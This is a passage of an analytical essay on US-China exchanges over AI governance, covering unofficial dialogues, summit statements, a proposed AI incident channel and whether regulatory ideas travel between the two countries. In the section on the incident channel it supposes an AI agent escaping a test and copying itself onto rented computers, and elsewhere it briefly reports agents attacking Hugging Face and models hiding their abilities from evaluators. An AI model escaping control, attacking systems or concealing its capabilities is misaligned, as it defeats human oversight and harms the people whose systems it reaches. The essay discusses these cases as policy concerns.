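Participants' biggest claim concerns November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dates are consistent with this claim. In April 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both teams shared this view. Kahl said in January 2025 that the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

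Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further at the same event and credited the "publication of a common glossary". He was probably wrong, because the teams had agreed on the principle at least four months before they published the glossaries, and the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions.

Kahl led the American team and Forrest helped pay for it, so both have reason to think well of the project. Neither named an official who had used the group's work. Both governments also had an obvious interest in keeping machines from starting a nuclear war. Even if neither needed to borrow the idea, the talks may still have helped by showing officials that the other side would accept such a statement.

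The evidence about the first official talks on AI is also mixed. An American who attended the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that the November 2023 Biden–Xi summit probably would not have produced a result on AI without Track II dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. That summit led to the government talks in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for those talks.

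In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the official talks "shambolic" and said the two delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Participants in the unofficial dialogue had spent nearly five years clarifying what each side meant. Their work may have helped persuade leaders to hold a meeting, but it did little to prepare the officials who attended.

### The sceptics and the participants' replies

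The same people keep meeting in these dialogues. Bengio and Yao took part in the first IDAIS meeting and signed the Shanghai statement almost two years later. Fu Ying, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, also signed it. Knowing each other makes it easier for them to discuss sensitive subjects, but an agreement among people who have worried about AI for years is weak evidence of their governments' views.

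In the China Focus essay, Li argues that a further problem is that American participants move in different circles from the security experts who brief Congress. Li also complains that no mechanism brings the glossary's definitions into NIST's work. The essay overrates the glossary, which lacks the definition of "frontier model" that Li credits to it, and the American team had taken many of its definitions from the Pentagon and NIST. But the broader point is reasonable, because although the Thailand group had access to the Pentagon in 2024, partly through its members' former colleagues, such access can disappear when a new administration replaces those colleagues.

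Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which raises doubts about how freely they can speak. Li notes that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal opinion or an official one. Schneider observed that the Pentagon had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The Chinese panellists did disagree with each other at the public event in 2025, where Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as a human, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists firmly expected it. That shows some independence, though contradicting a colleague's forecast is much safer than criticising the Chinese military.

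Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants in these talks might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced their country's systems are. The former official in the Thailand group assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence but did not mind, reasoning that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver the Americans' message faster.

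David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and used to work in government, responds to the sceptics with a more modest case for Track II. In the conversation with Hass, he said that the talks explore ideas rather than policies, and that they can never offer more access than official talks. Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so outsiders can do that work for them. Governments can then use or ignore the results, with "total deniability" either way.

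Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with a sudden advance after several meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Chinese participants give a similar account. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" as relations worsened, and Xiao has said that new American sanctions made the meetings harder. Hass's description is fair but difficult to disprove, because a defender of the dialogues can describe any failed meeting as preparation for a later success.

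Even supporters of dialogue think it needs official backing to go further. Kyle Chan, a colleague of Hass's, welcomed the two governments' 2026 decision to hold regular talks on AI. He told a Brookings audience that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

The deniability Edelman describes also limits the evidence on Track II talks. Officials who take an idea from a private meeting with a rival country's experts have good reason not to say so. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the talks had no influence, but it means most testimony in favour of the talks comes from people who took part in them or paid for them.

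## What do talks between the two governments pass on?

A government can't disown its own meetings as it can a Track II dialogue, and both sides usually publish something afterwards. On AI, though, each government has mostly written its own account, so outsiders have to compare the two to see what the officials agreed on.

The public accounts of these talks from May 2024 to November 2026 describe principles and plans for later exchanges. They do not describe either government giving the other a test method or draft rule.

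### From Geneva to Lima

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. Officials from the offices that write AI rules and guidance in each country also attended. China sent officials from the CAC and its science ministry, and the United States sent officials from the Commerce Department, which houses NIST.

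The delegations described their approaches to AI risk. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

Chinese officials had a chance to hear about Biden's executive order at the Geneva talks, four months before TC260 released a framework that borrowed wording from the order. But the order was already public, so TC260 could have borrowed the wording without the talks.

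Biden and Xi went further in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting describe this in nearly the same words.

The Pentagon had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022, Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. The timing, the contact between the two governments and the wording all suggest that the United States influenced what China said. There is less reason to think that China changed its practice, because its leaders already kept tight control of their nuclear weapons and had little reason to let a machine decide whether to use them.

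The statement is also narrow, because it only requires that a human make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite data wrongly reports a missile attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a counterstrike. Neither government would have violated the statement, because a human made the decision. The two governments published no definition of human control and no way to check whether the other side maintains it.

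### The pause in 2025

The two governments held no second AI dialogue in 2025. Trump succeeded Biden that January, political appointees who had worked on the first dialogue left office, and tariffs and export controls came to dominate the relationship. Officials still met about trade.

Chinese laboratories kept using foreign methods while official talks were paused, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did for its July 2025 risk framework. The material it borrowed was public, so the pause is weak evidence about methods that governments keep to themselves. Official talks might be the only way to share those methods.

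### Mythos and the Beijing summit

AI was back on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. David Lawder of Reuters reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Such a protocol could pass on practical knowledge, such as how developers check users' identities or respond when a user starts writing malware.

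The focus on non-state groups fits the worries of that spring. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to hack software. According to Lawder, Mythos exposed serious weaknesses that banks and other companies had to repair urgently, and officials warned that criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt the financial system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the administration on AI talks with China while his department helped the 11 largest American banks fix their software.

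Lawder reported that the talks came as Mythos was causing alarm, but quoted no official who said the model led Washington to resume them. Trump had accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing in November 2025, months before Anthropic announced the model, so Mythos can't explain the summit itself. It may well explain why AI was on the agenda, and why the planned protocol dealt with hackers rather than, say, deepfakes.

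Bessent offered another explanation for the talks, telling CNBC that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. He said he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. His explanation puts American policy in a good light, but he leaves out the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which Beijing had called for international cooperation on AI risks in October 2023.

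A simpler possibility is that both governments were responding to Mythos itself. Banks in both countries depend on software with undiscovered flaws, so a tool that finds and exploits those flaws threatens both. Each government could have seen the need for protection without learning of it from the other.

Bessent described the sharing of practices in May as one-way. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "then roll those out to the world".

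### New York and the state visit

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on the weekend before Xi's September state visit. On September 20, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Bessent wanted the two countries to move from being "opaque" towards "more transparency". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

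Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry presented the meeting as more significant. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier.

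The change of venue affects what the talks can pass on. In New York, finance and trade officials led the talks, and AI shared the agenda with tariffs and a new Board of Trade. Neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry is its country's main body for AI testing, so if one side explained a good way to test a model, someone would still have to take the explanation to CAISI or the CAC.

At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The agreement that followed avoided this dispute by setting up ways to discuss risks without requiring either country to regulate anything.

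### One agreement, two names

Each government announced the results separately. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday, September 25, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes its main terms. China's version appears in a Xinhua report of four short paragraphs, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

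| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which both sides had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
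| Agreement on a shared term | Announced | Not mentioned |

Xinhua's report and Berkowitz's summary match on the dialogue and the channel, but neither mentions the May protocol against non-state groups. The officials may have made it part of the dialogue or dropped it.

Only the White House said that China had agreed to a new name. Chinese officials and state media kept using the old one, while American officials regularly said "SI". Two days after the announcement, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" in its account of what Xi told Trump.

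Without a joint text, outsiders can't tell what the Chinese side accepted. Its negotiators may have agreed to let the Americans use the Americans' preferred term in an American document. The White House may have treated a polite remark by Xi about the term as consent, or it may have exaggerated.

Two months of Chinese statements show that China did not adopt the term. They are better evidence than the only acknowledgement, which came from the United States, the government that had invented the usage and wanted others to follow it.

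News reports can make such a claim seem more certain than it is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the shared term to the White House, but a summary attached to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) listed it without attribution among the things the two presidents had agreed on. A researcher relying on that summary might record a successful transfer.

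The name could also cause confusion about which incidents to report. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A Chinese official who translated "SI incident" literally might think the channel was only for future superintelligent systems, and fail to report an ordinary AI agent that had hacked a bank. Xinhua's term, "AI-related incidents", avoids that misunderstanding, but it is broad enough to include a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

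### What the incident channel still needs

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to Berkowitz. Officials also have to agree on when to use it and what the person at the other end should do, which is harder than setting up the line.

Suppose an American company discovers that an AI agent has escaped from a test and is copying itself onto rented computers in Shanghai. The company has to tell the US government before the government can warn China. Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The agent has done no damage so far, so one official might call the incident a national security threat and another a software fault.

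If American officials decide to alert China that an AI agent has escaped, someone in Beijing has to be on duty to receive the message. That person needs enough technical knowledge to ask the right questions and enough authority to get the affected computers disconnected. The Americans have to decide how much to reveal, because a full description of how the agent escaped might help someone attack other systems. Both sides also need to know whether Chinese officials must act on the warning, keep it secret or report back.

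Very little of this is public:

| What the channel needs | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|
| A threshold for sending an alert | General phrases, such as "serious incidents" and incidents that could affect national security |
| Staff to send and receive alerts | Nothing |
| A deadline | Alerts should be prompt |
| Agreed contents for an alert | Nothing |
| Duties after an alert | Nothing |

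The officials may have settled some of these points in private, but one Chinese source suggests that they had not done so by the start of October. Someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

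The account thought those issues should begin with how to define a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The two sides would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. 玉渊谭天 also argued that without a reporting system there would be no collection of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing.

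If the governments did build up such a collection, they could use the channel to learn from each other's failures as well as to pass on warnings. For example, ten reports of agents escaping through the same kind of flaw would show evaluators in both countries what to test for.

The duty to answer matters because China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI-guided drone hit a ship, officials would need to know in advance whether to use the military line or the AI channel.

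### Bessent's promise to exchange testing practices

Bessent made the most specific promise about AI testing on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, as well as best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Treasury released the text of the speech, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the main passage.

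Bessent said the two countries had agreed to set up the incident channel, but only that they "expect" to exchange testing practices. Xinhua's September report had described a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with no mention of test methods.

Still, Bessent's wording had changed. In May he spoke of American practices for the rest of the world to adopt, and in November he spoke of an exchange. The new language may reflect a real change in what Washington wanted from the dialogue. It also suited the occasion, a gala for an organisation devoted to better relations with China, nine days before Trump was due to meet Xi.

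An exchange could be useful without giving away anything dangerous. Evaluators could explain how many attempts they give a model, how they check whether it is hiding its abilities, or how they decide that a safeguard has failed. Sharing the test material itself would be harder, because questions about building a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a working cyberattack scenario could help an attacker.

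It isn't clear who would exchange the practices. CAISI has the relevant experience on the American side, but if the reported pause on its evaluation reports was still in effect, Bessent was offering to share practices with Beijing that the American public could not read about. Evaluators at the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could probably use an American method, but only if the trade officials included them.

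### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In an interview with the American broadcaster NBC, Trump said the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to a summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

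Bessent announced a more substantial result the next day in a CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

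These statements don't all mean the same thing. Suppose an officer orders an attack and sends out a hundred drones that choose their own targets. The attack meets Bessent's last version because a human was involved in starting it, but it probably fails his first because the drones make many military decisions on their own. A defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles raises the same problem.

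The evidence for this understanding on military AI is also weaker than the evidence for the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. Both governments published the nuclear statement, whereas the account of the military understanding comes from an American official's description on television. Xi's remark about human control referred to AI in general, and Xinhua's report did not mention weapons. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

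Both governments had announced that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place in November at the latest. By the end of that month, neither government was known to have announced that the round had taken place or to have published any results from it. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen did not mention the round. On November 24, the Chinese magazine Caixin published a commentary on the dialogue by Gilad Abiri, with a photo caption that still described the round as set for that month.

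The officials may have met without announcing it. China's commerce ministry did not describe the September talks as an AI dialogue until four days after they ended. They may instead have counted the leaders' discussion as the next round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Or they may have postponed that round. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, which probably made scheduling harder, although the presidents still met.

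Neither government has published anything to show that the exchange of testing practices has begun. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That topic is close to the subject Bessent raised in New York and to the work of Chinese and American evaluators. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

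## Do ideas also move from China to the United States?

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would let American officials learn about Chinese methods from the people who use them. For now, Americans who work on AI policy but don't read Chinese depend on a few translators and newsletters.

### Who translates Chinese AI policy

Stanford University's DigiChina project translates Chinese laws and policy papers on technology and publishes commentary on them. Georgetown's CSET also translates technical standards. China Law Translate, which Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School founded, covers Chinese law in general. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about AI for the newsletter ChinAI. Concordia AI's newsletter focuses on safety.

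Researchers and journalists use this work and pass some of it on to officials. Ding, for example, testified before the Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023. Chan, the Brookings researcher, cited work by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang in written testimony for a House committee on China in April 2026, but the citation was for figures on Chinese scientists at a leading AI conference, not for anything about regulation. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, relied on an Axios report to describe China's deepfake and disclosure rules to its readers.

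National regulations usually appear in English quickly. DigiChina translated the CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI within days. Technical standards take longer, and GB/T 45654 took thirteen months. Many local rules and academic articles never appear in English.

Even a translated document may attract little attention. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* argues that Western coverage often overlooks three draft AI laws by Chinese legal scholars. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would make companies pay at least twelve months' wages for retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. It would also require the makers of AI agents to let users withdraw an agent's permissions and shut it down. A draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would hold the maker of a base model fully liable for misuse it knew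 or should have known about.

American legislators could have read early versions of these two drafts, which DigiChina and CSET had translated by 2024. They also had a reason to read them, because a 2019 draft by scholars resembles China's 2021 personal data law in some respects.

### Looking for a borrowed rule

The two Chinese policies that Americans could most easily copy are registering AI models before release and labeling AI-generated content. Americans have proposed or adopted something similar to each.

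In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to the Press Herald. Nothing suggests that he took the idea from China, although the CAC had published its draft rules five weeks earlier and China's filing procedure later came to work much like a licence. American agencies have long licensed nuclear plants and approved drugs before sale, and Altman wanted the licence to depend on safety standards, whereas the Chinese draft was mostly about content.

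American measures to label AI-generated content followed China's, but the timing alone is poor evidence of borrowing. China's deep synthesis rule made watermarks compulsory in January 2023. That July, leading American companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks, and in 2024 California passed a law requiring large providers to put hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio. Neither the promise nor the law mentions China. American companies were already working on ways to record where an image came from, and American legislators had worried about deepfakes for years.

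No known federal bill or agency paper names a Chinese safety rule as its model, though Congress produces so much draft legislation and testimony that someone may yet find an example. Another ChinaFile contributor thinks other governments could learn from China which regulatory "levers work and which don't", even if their goals differ. So far, American politicians have mentioned Chinese rules mainly to argue that the United States must stay ahead.

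### Schumer's "wake-up call"

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023. Two days later, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, announced a push to regulate AI. The law firm Pillsbury later wrote that the announcement came "in response to" the Chinese rules.

Schumer's press release, Senate Democrats' *Schumer launches major effort to get ahead of artificial intelligence*, makes a weaker claim. It calls the Chinese draft a "wake-up call to the nation" but adds that Schumer had been circulating his framework for months. Shepardson's Reuters report includes both points. The draft therefore can't have given Schumer the idea, though it may have affected when he announced it. Axios' *Scoop* (2023), which drew on a source briefed on the proposal, mentions concern that China was racing ahead in shaping AI's rules but doesn't mention the CAC's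 draft.

The contents also differed. Under Schumer's framework, companies would disclose who trained an algorithm and for whom, say where its data came from, explain how it reached its answers, and set ethical boundaries. According to the Press Herald, they would also have to let independent experts test their technology before release and show users the results. The Chinese draft also required a security assessment before release, but companies would submit it to the authorities. A week later, Schumer named the 2022 American law that subsidised chip factories as a possible model for AI legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schumer Says Congress May Give Support — and Guardrails — for AI* (2023).

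Schumer's use of China is closest to what Shipan and Volden call competition. He wanted the United States rather than China to write the world's rules for AI, so a Chinese draft made American delay look riskier but gave him no guidance on what an American law should contain. His argument also had limited effect. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found Congress still at an impasse over AI in September 2026.

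### China as a reason not to regulate

Opponents of regulation have cited China more often, and probably with more success. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and tied it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules.

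Transformer has a stake in this debate, since its main funder also pays for work on catastrophic AI risks. But Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also found that the "beat China" message came largely from the industry. Companies don't always use the message to argue for looser rules. Anthropic has cited the rivalry with China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

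Trump made the argument on May 21, 2026, when he called off the signing of an order under which developers would voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. He said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He had been in Beijing the week before, where his officials were discussing AI guardrails with the Chinese.

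Trump may have had other reasons. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) credits lobbying by technology figures, who may have persuaded him with the argument about China or with something else. His statement shows that he considered China a good public reason for the decision, but China may not be what changed his mind.

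The delay lasted twelve days. On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that requested a month of access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If the argument about China was decisive, it shortened the government's access to each model by two months but did not stop the policy.

The warning about China carried less weight a few weeks later. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that by July 1, Anthropic had halted its activities for two weeks after an export restriction and could release its Mythos 5 model only to certain federal agencies and companies. OpenAI had scaled back the launch of its GPT 5.6 models at the government's request. Critics again warned that China would benefit. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* complained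 that cheap Chinese models might nearly match one that the White House had blocked a month earlier. This time officials had apparently decided that releasing the models was a greater risk than helping China.

### Sheehan's reply

The day after Trump signed the order, Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner had argued that federal rules would make America lose its lead over Chinese competitors who were not bound by them. But those competitors had to follow Chinese rules, which were stricter than anything in either version of Trump's order.

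Under the rules, some companies waited months for permission to release a chatbot, and others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. Sheehan acknowledges these drawbacks, and he doesn't claim that the rules caused the success. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation. China has plenty of talent, and he attributes America's recent gains, including Mythos, to its advantage in capital and computing power.

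This is good evidence against the claim that a country can't regulate AI and compete. It is weaker evidence against the claim that regulation slows companies down, because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the filing procedure. They were also catching up, which may be easier than staying ahead. Chan testified that Chinese laboratories have distilled American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, though he added that this can't account for all their progress. To the extent that distillation helped, the Chinese record is a poor guide to how the same rules would affect the leading companies.

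Sheehan also thinks Washington can learn from Beijing, though he warns against simply imitating it. Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible" (*xiao, kuai, ling*). They issue narrow rules on particular problems, reuse the tools from earlier rules, and leave the details to technical standards. When they began meeting companies about algorithms in 2022, their understanding of the technology was crude. Their understanding improved over years of working out tests with those companies, and enforcement became more reasonable as a result. Sheehan thinks CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic gives American officials similar experience, and he wants more of it.

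That would be a lesson about method, and it would be hard to trace if anyone applied it. If a CAISI manager read Sheehan and then arranged more meetings with developers, there would be no Chinese wording to identify the source. The meetings could also have grown out of existing work, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already letting the centre test their models.

### The American measures of 2026

By the end of 2026, American policy looked more like China's than it had a year earlier. The government was asking to see models before release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six developers signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, and that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough power,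 bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that it has no enforcement mechanism.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

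| | American measures of 2026 | Chinese rules for public chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Government check before release | Up to 30 days of access, if the developer agrees | Filing with the CAC, plus testing by its local offices |
| Internal staff | A team to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026 | Staff and procedures for reviewing algorithms, required since 2022 |
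| Outside assessor | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Optional, as companies may assess themselves |
| Board oversight | Independent committee, which should aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | None required |
| Main concern | Hacking and loss of control | Forbidden content |

The closest match is the check before release, but almost any government worried about a product will want to see it before the public does. There were also plenty of American proposals to draw on. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, in the same week as the order, OpenAI published a plan for federal oversight and two members of Congress published a draft AI bill. These documents came too late to be the order's source, but they show that Americans were working on the subject without needing a Chinese example.

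A closer comparison would need the order's testing framework, which was still confidential in September. Outsiders could not tell whether it contained TC260's question counts or pass rates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

The accord's outside auditors and board committees have a more obvious source in American company law. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to maintain internal controls over their accounts and to have an independent board committee oversee an outside auditor. The accord's requirements are very similar, but apply to AI models instead of accounts. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that set the December deadlines, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces that law. This doesn't prove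 where the drafters found the idea, but the accord matches Sarbanes-Oxley much more closely than it matches the Chinese rules, which leave out the board and make the outside assessor optional.

Chinese state media had an obvious interest in pointing out any Chinese influence on the accord. A short Xinhua report, *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* (Wang and Hu, 2026), mentions none, saying only that the accord involves "internal and external review". Because the report is so short, the omission is weak evidence against such influence.

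Some of the similarity comes from both countries reacting to the same events. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the White House's change of course to Mythos and similar models. By September there had also been a series of security failures, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chinese officials worried about Mythos too, and ChinaFile reports that they tried to get access to it but failed. These events can explain why both governments paid more attention to hacking and loss of control in 2026, but China's filing procedure began three years earlier, so the two countries arrived at checks before release for different reasons.

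### Less borrowing, or less willingness to admit it?

The evidence that ideas move from China to the United States is far weaker than the evidence that they move the other way. No American document is known to have copied a Chinese one, whereas TC260's first framework copied a White House definition. The closest example is Jack Clark's interest in the Shanghai laboratory's test results, though that interest may not have changed anything at Anthropic.

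American officials would have good reason to hide that an idea came from China. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026. The head of a group funded by Meta said that legislators who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* describes real attempts at influence, including social media comments in which Chinese users of OpenAI's service blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Such operations make it easier to discredit anyone who cites China for honest reasons.

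The administration has been just as wary. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In June he called China overtaking the United States the "biggest risk" of AI, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that refusal alongside news of the accord, about a week after Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI risks. An aide who found a useful idea in a Chinese standard would have had good political reason not to say so.

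But copied wording can reveal a source that drafters don't acknowledge, as it did with TC260. CSET and DigiChina publish English translations, so an American drafter who copied from one could leave the same kind of trace. No such trace has been found, but nobody is known to have searched American rules for Chinese sources as thoroughly as Sheehan searched Chinese rules for foreign ones. There is also less American text to search, because Congress has passed no general AI law and the accord fits on a page.

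Americans also have ordinary reasons to borrow less. Their companies build most of the leading models and usually encounter new dangers first. One ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese developers still take their vocabulary, and even their idea of what counts as the frontier, from Silicon Valley. Another observes that each government has regulated AI much as it regulated the internet, with extensive rules in China and mostly markets and lawsuits in the United States. If the United States adopted a Chinese filing requirement, it would have no regulator like the CAC to receive the files.

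For binding rules, less borrowing is the better explanation, because the American measures have closer sources at home. Smaller lessons, such as a test question or a mistake to avoid, are harder to judge. An American official could take one from a translated Chinese standard without any public document showing it, and in Washington in 2026 would have had good reason not to mention it.

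## What blocks an idea or changes its meaning on the way?

An American official who wanted to use a Chinese testing standard would need political cover and would have to check that the standard's terms mean the same thing in Washington. A change of meaning can be harder to notice than a political obstacle, because both sides may believe they agree.

### What appears next to "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked for such differences by measuring which words appear close together in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They name only a few of the texts, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

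Their software moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared together inside it. It treated fixed phrases such as "high risk" as single words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software split the Chinese texts into words with the help of a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms.

Guo and Zhang then gave each pair of terms a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would by chance:

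NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. Two terms score 1 if they always appear together and 0 if they appear together only as often as chance predicts. Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them and "health" in 100. By chance, about 10 windows would contain both terms. If 50 do, the score is 2.32 ÷ 4.32, or about 0.54.

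| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health, security, trustworthy AI | 0.52, 0.32, 0.27 |
| United States | Robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | 0.38, 0.34, 0.23 |
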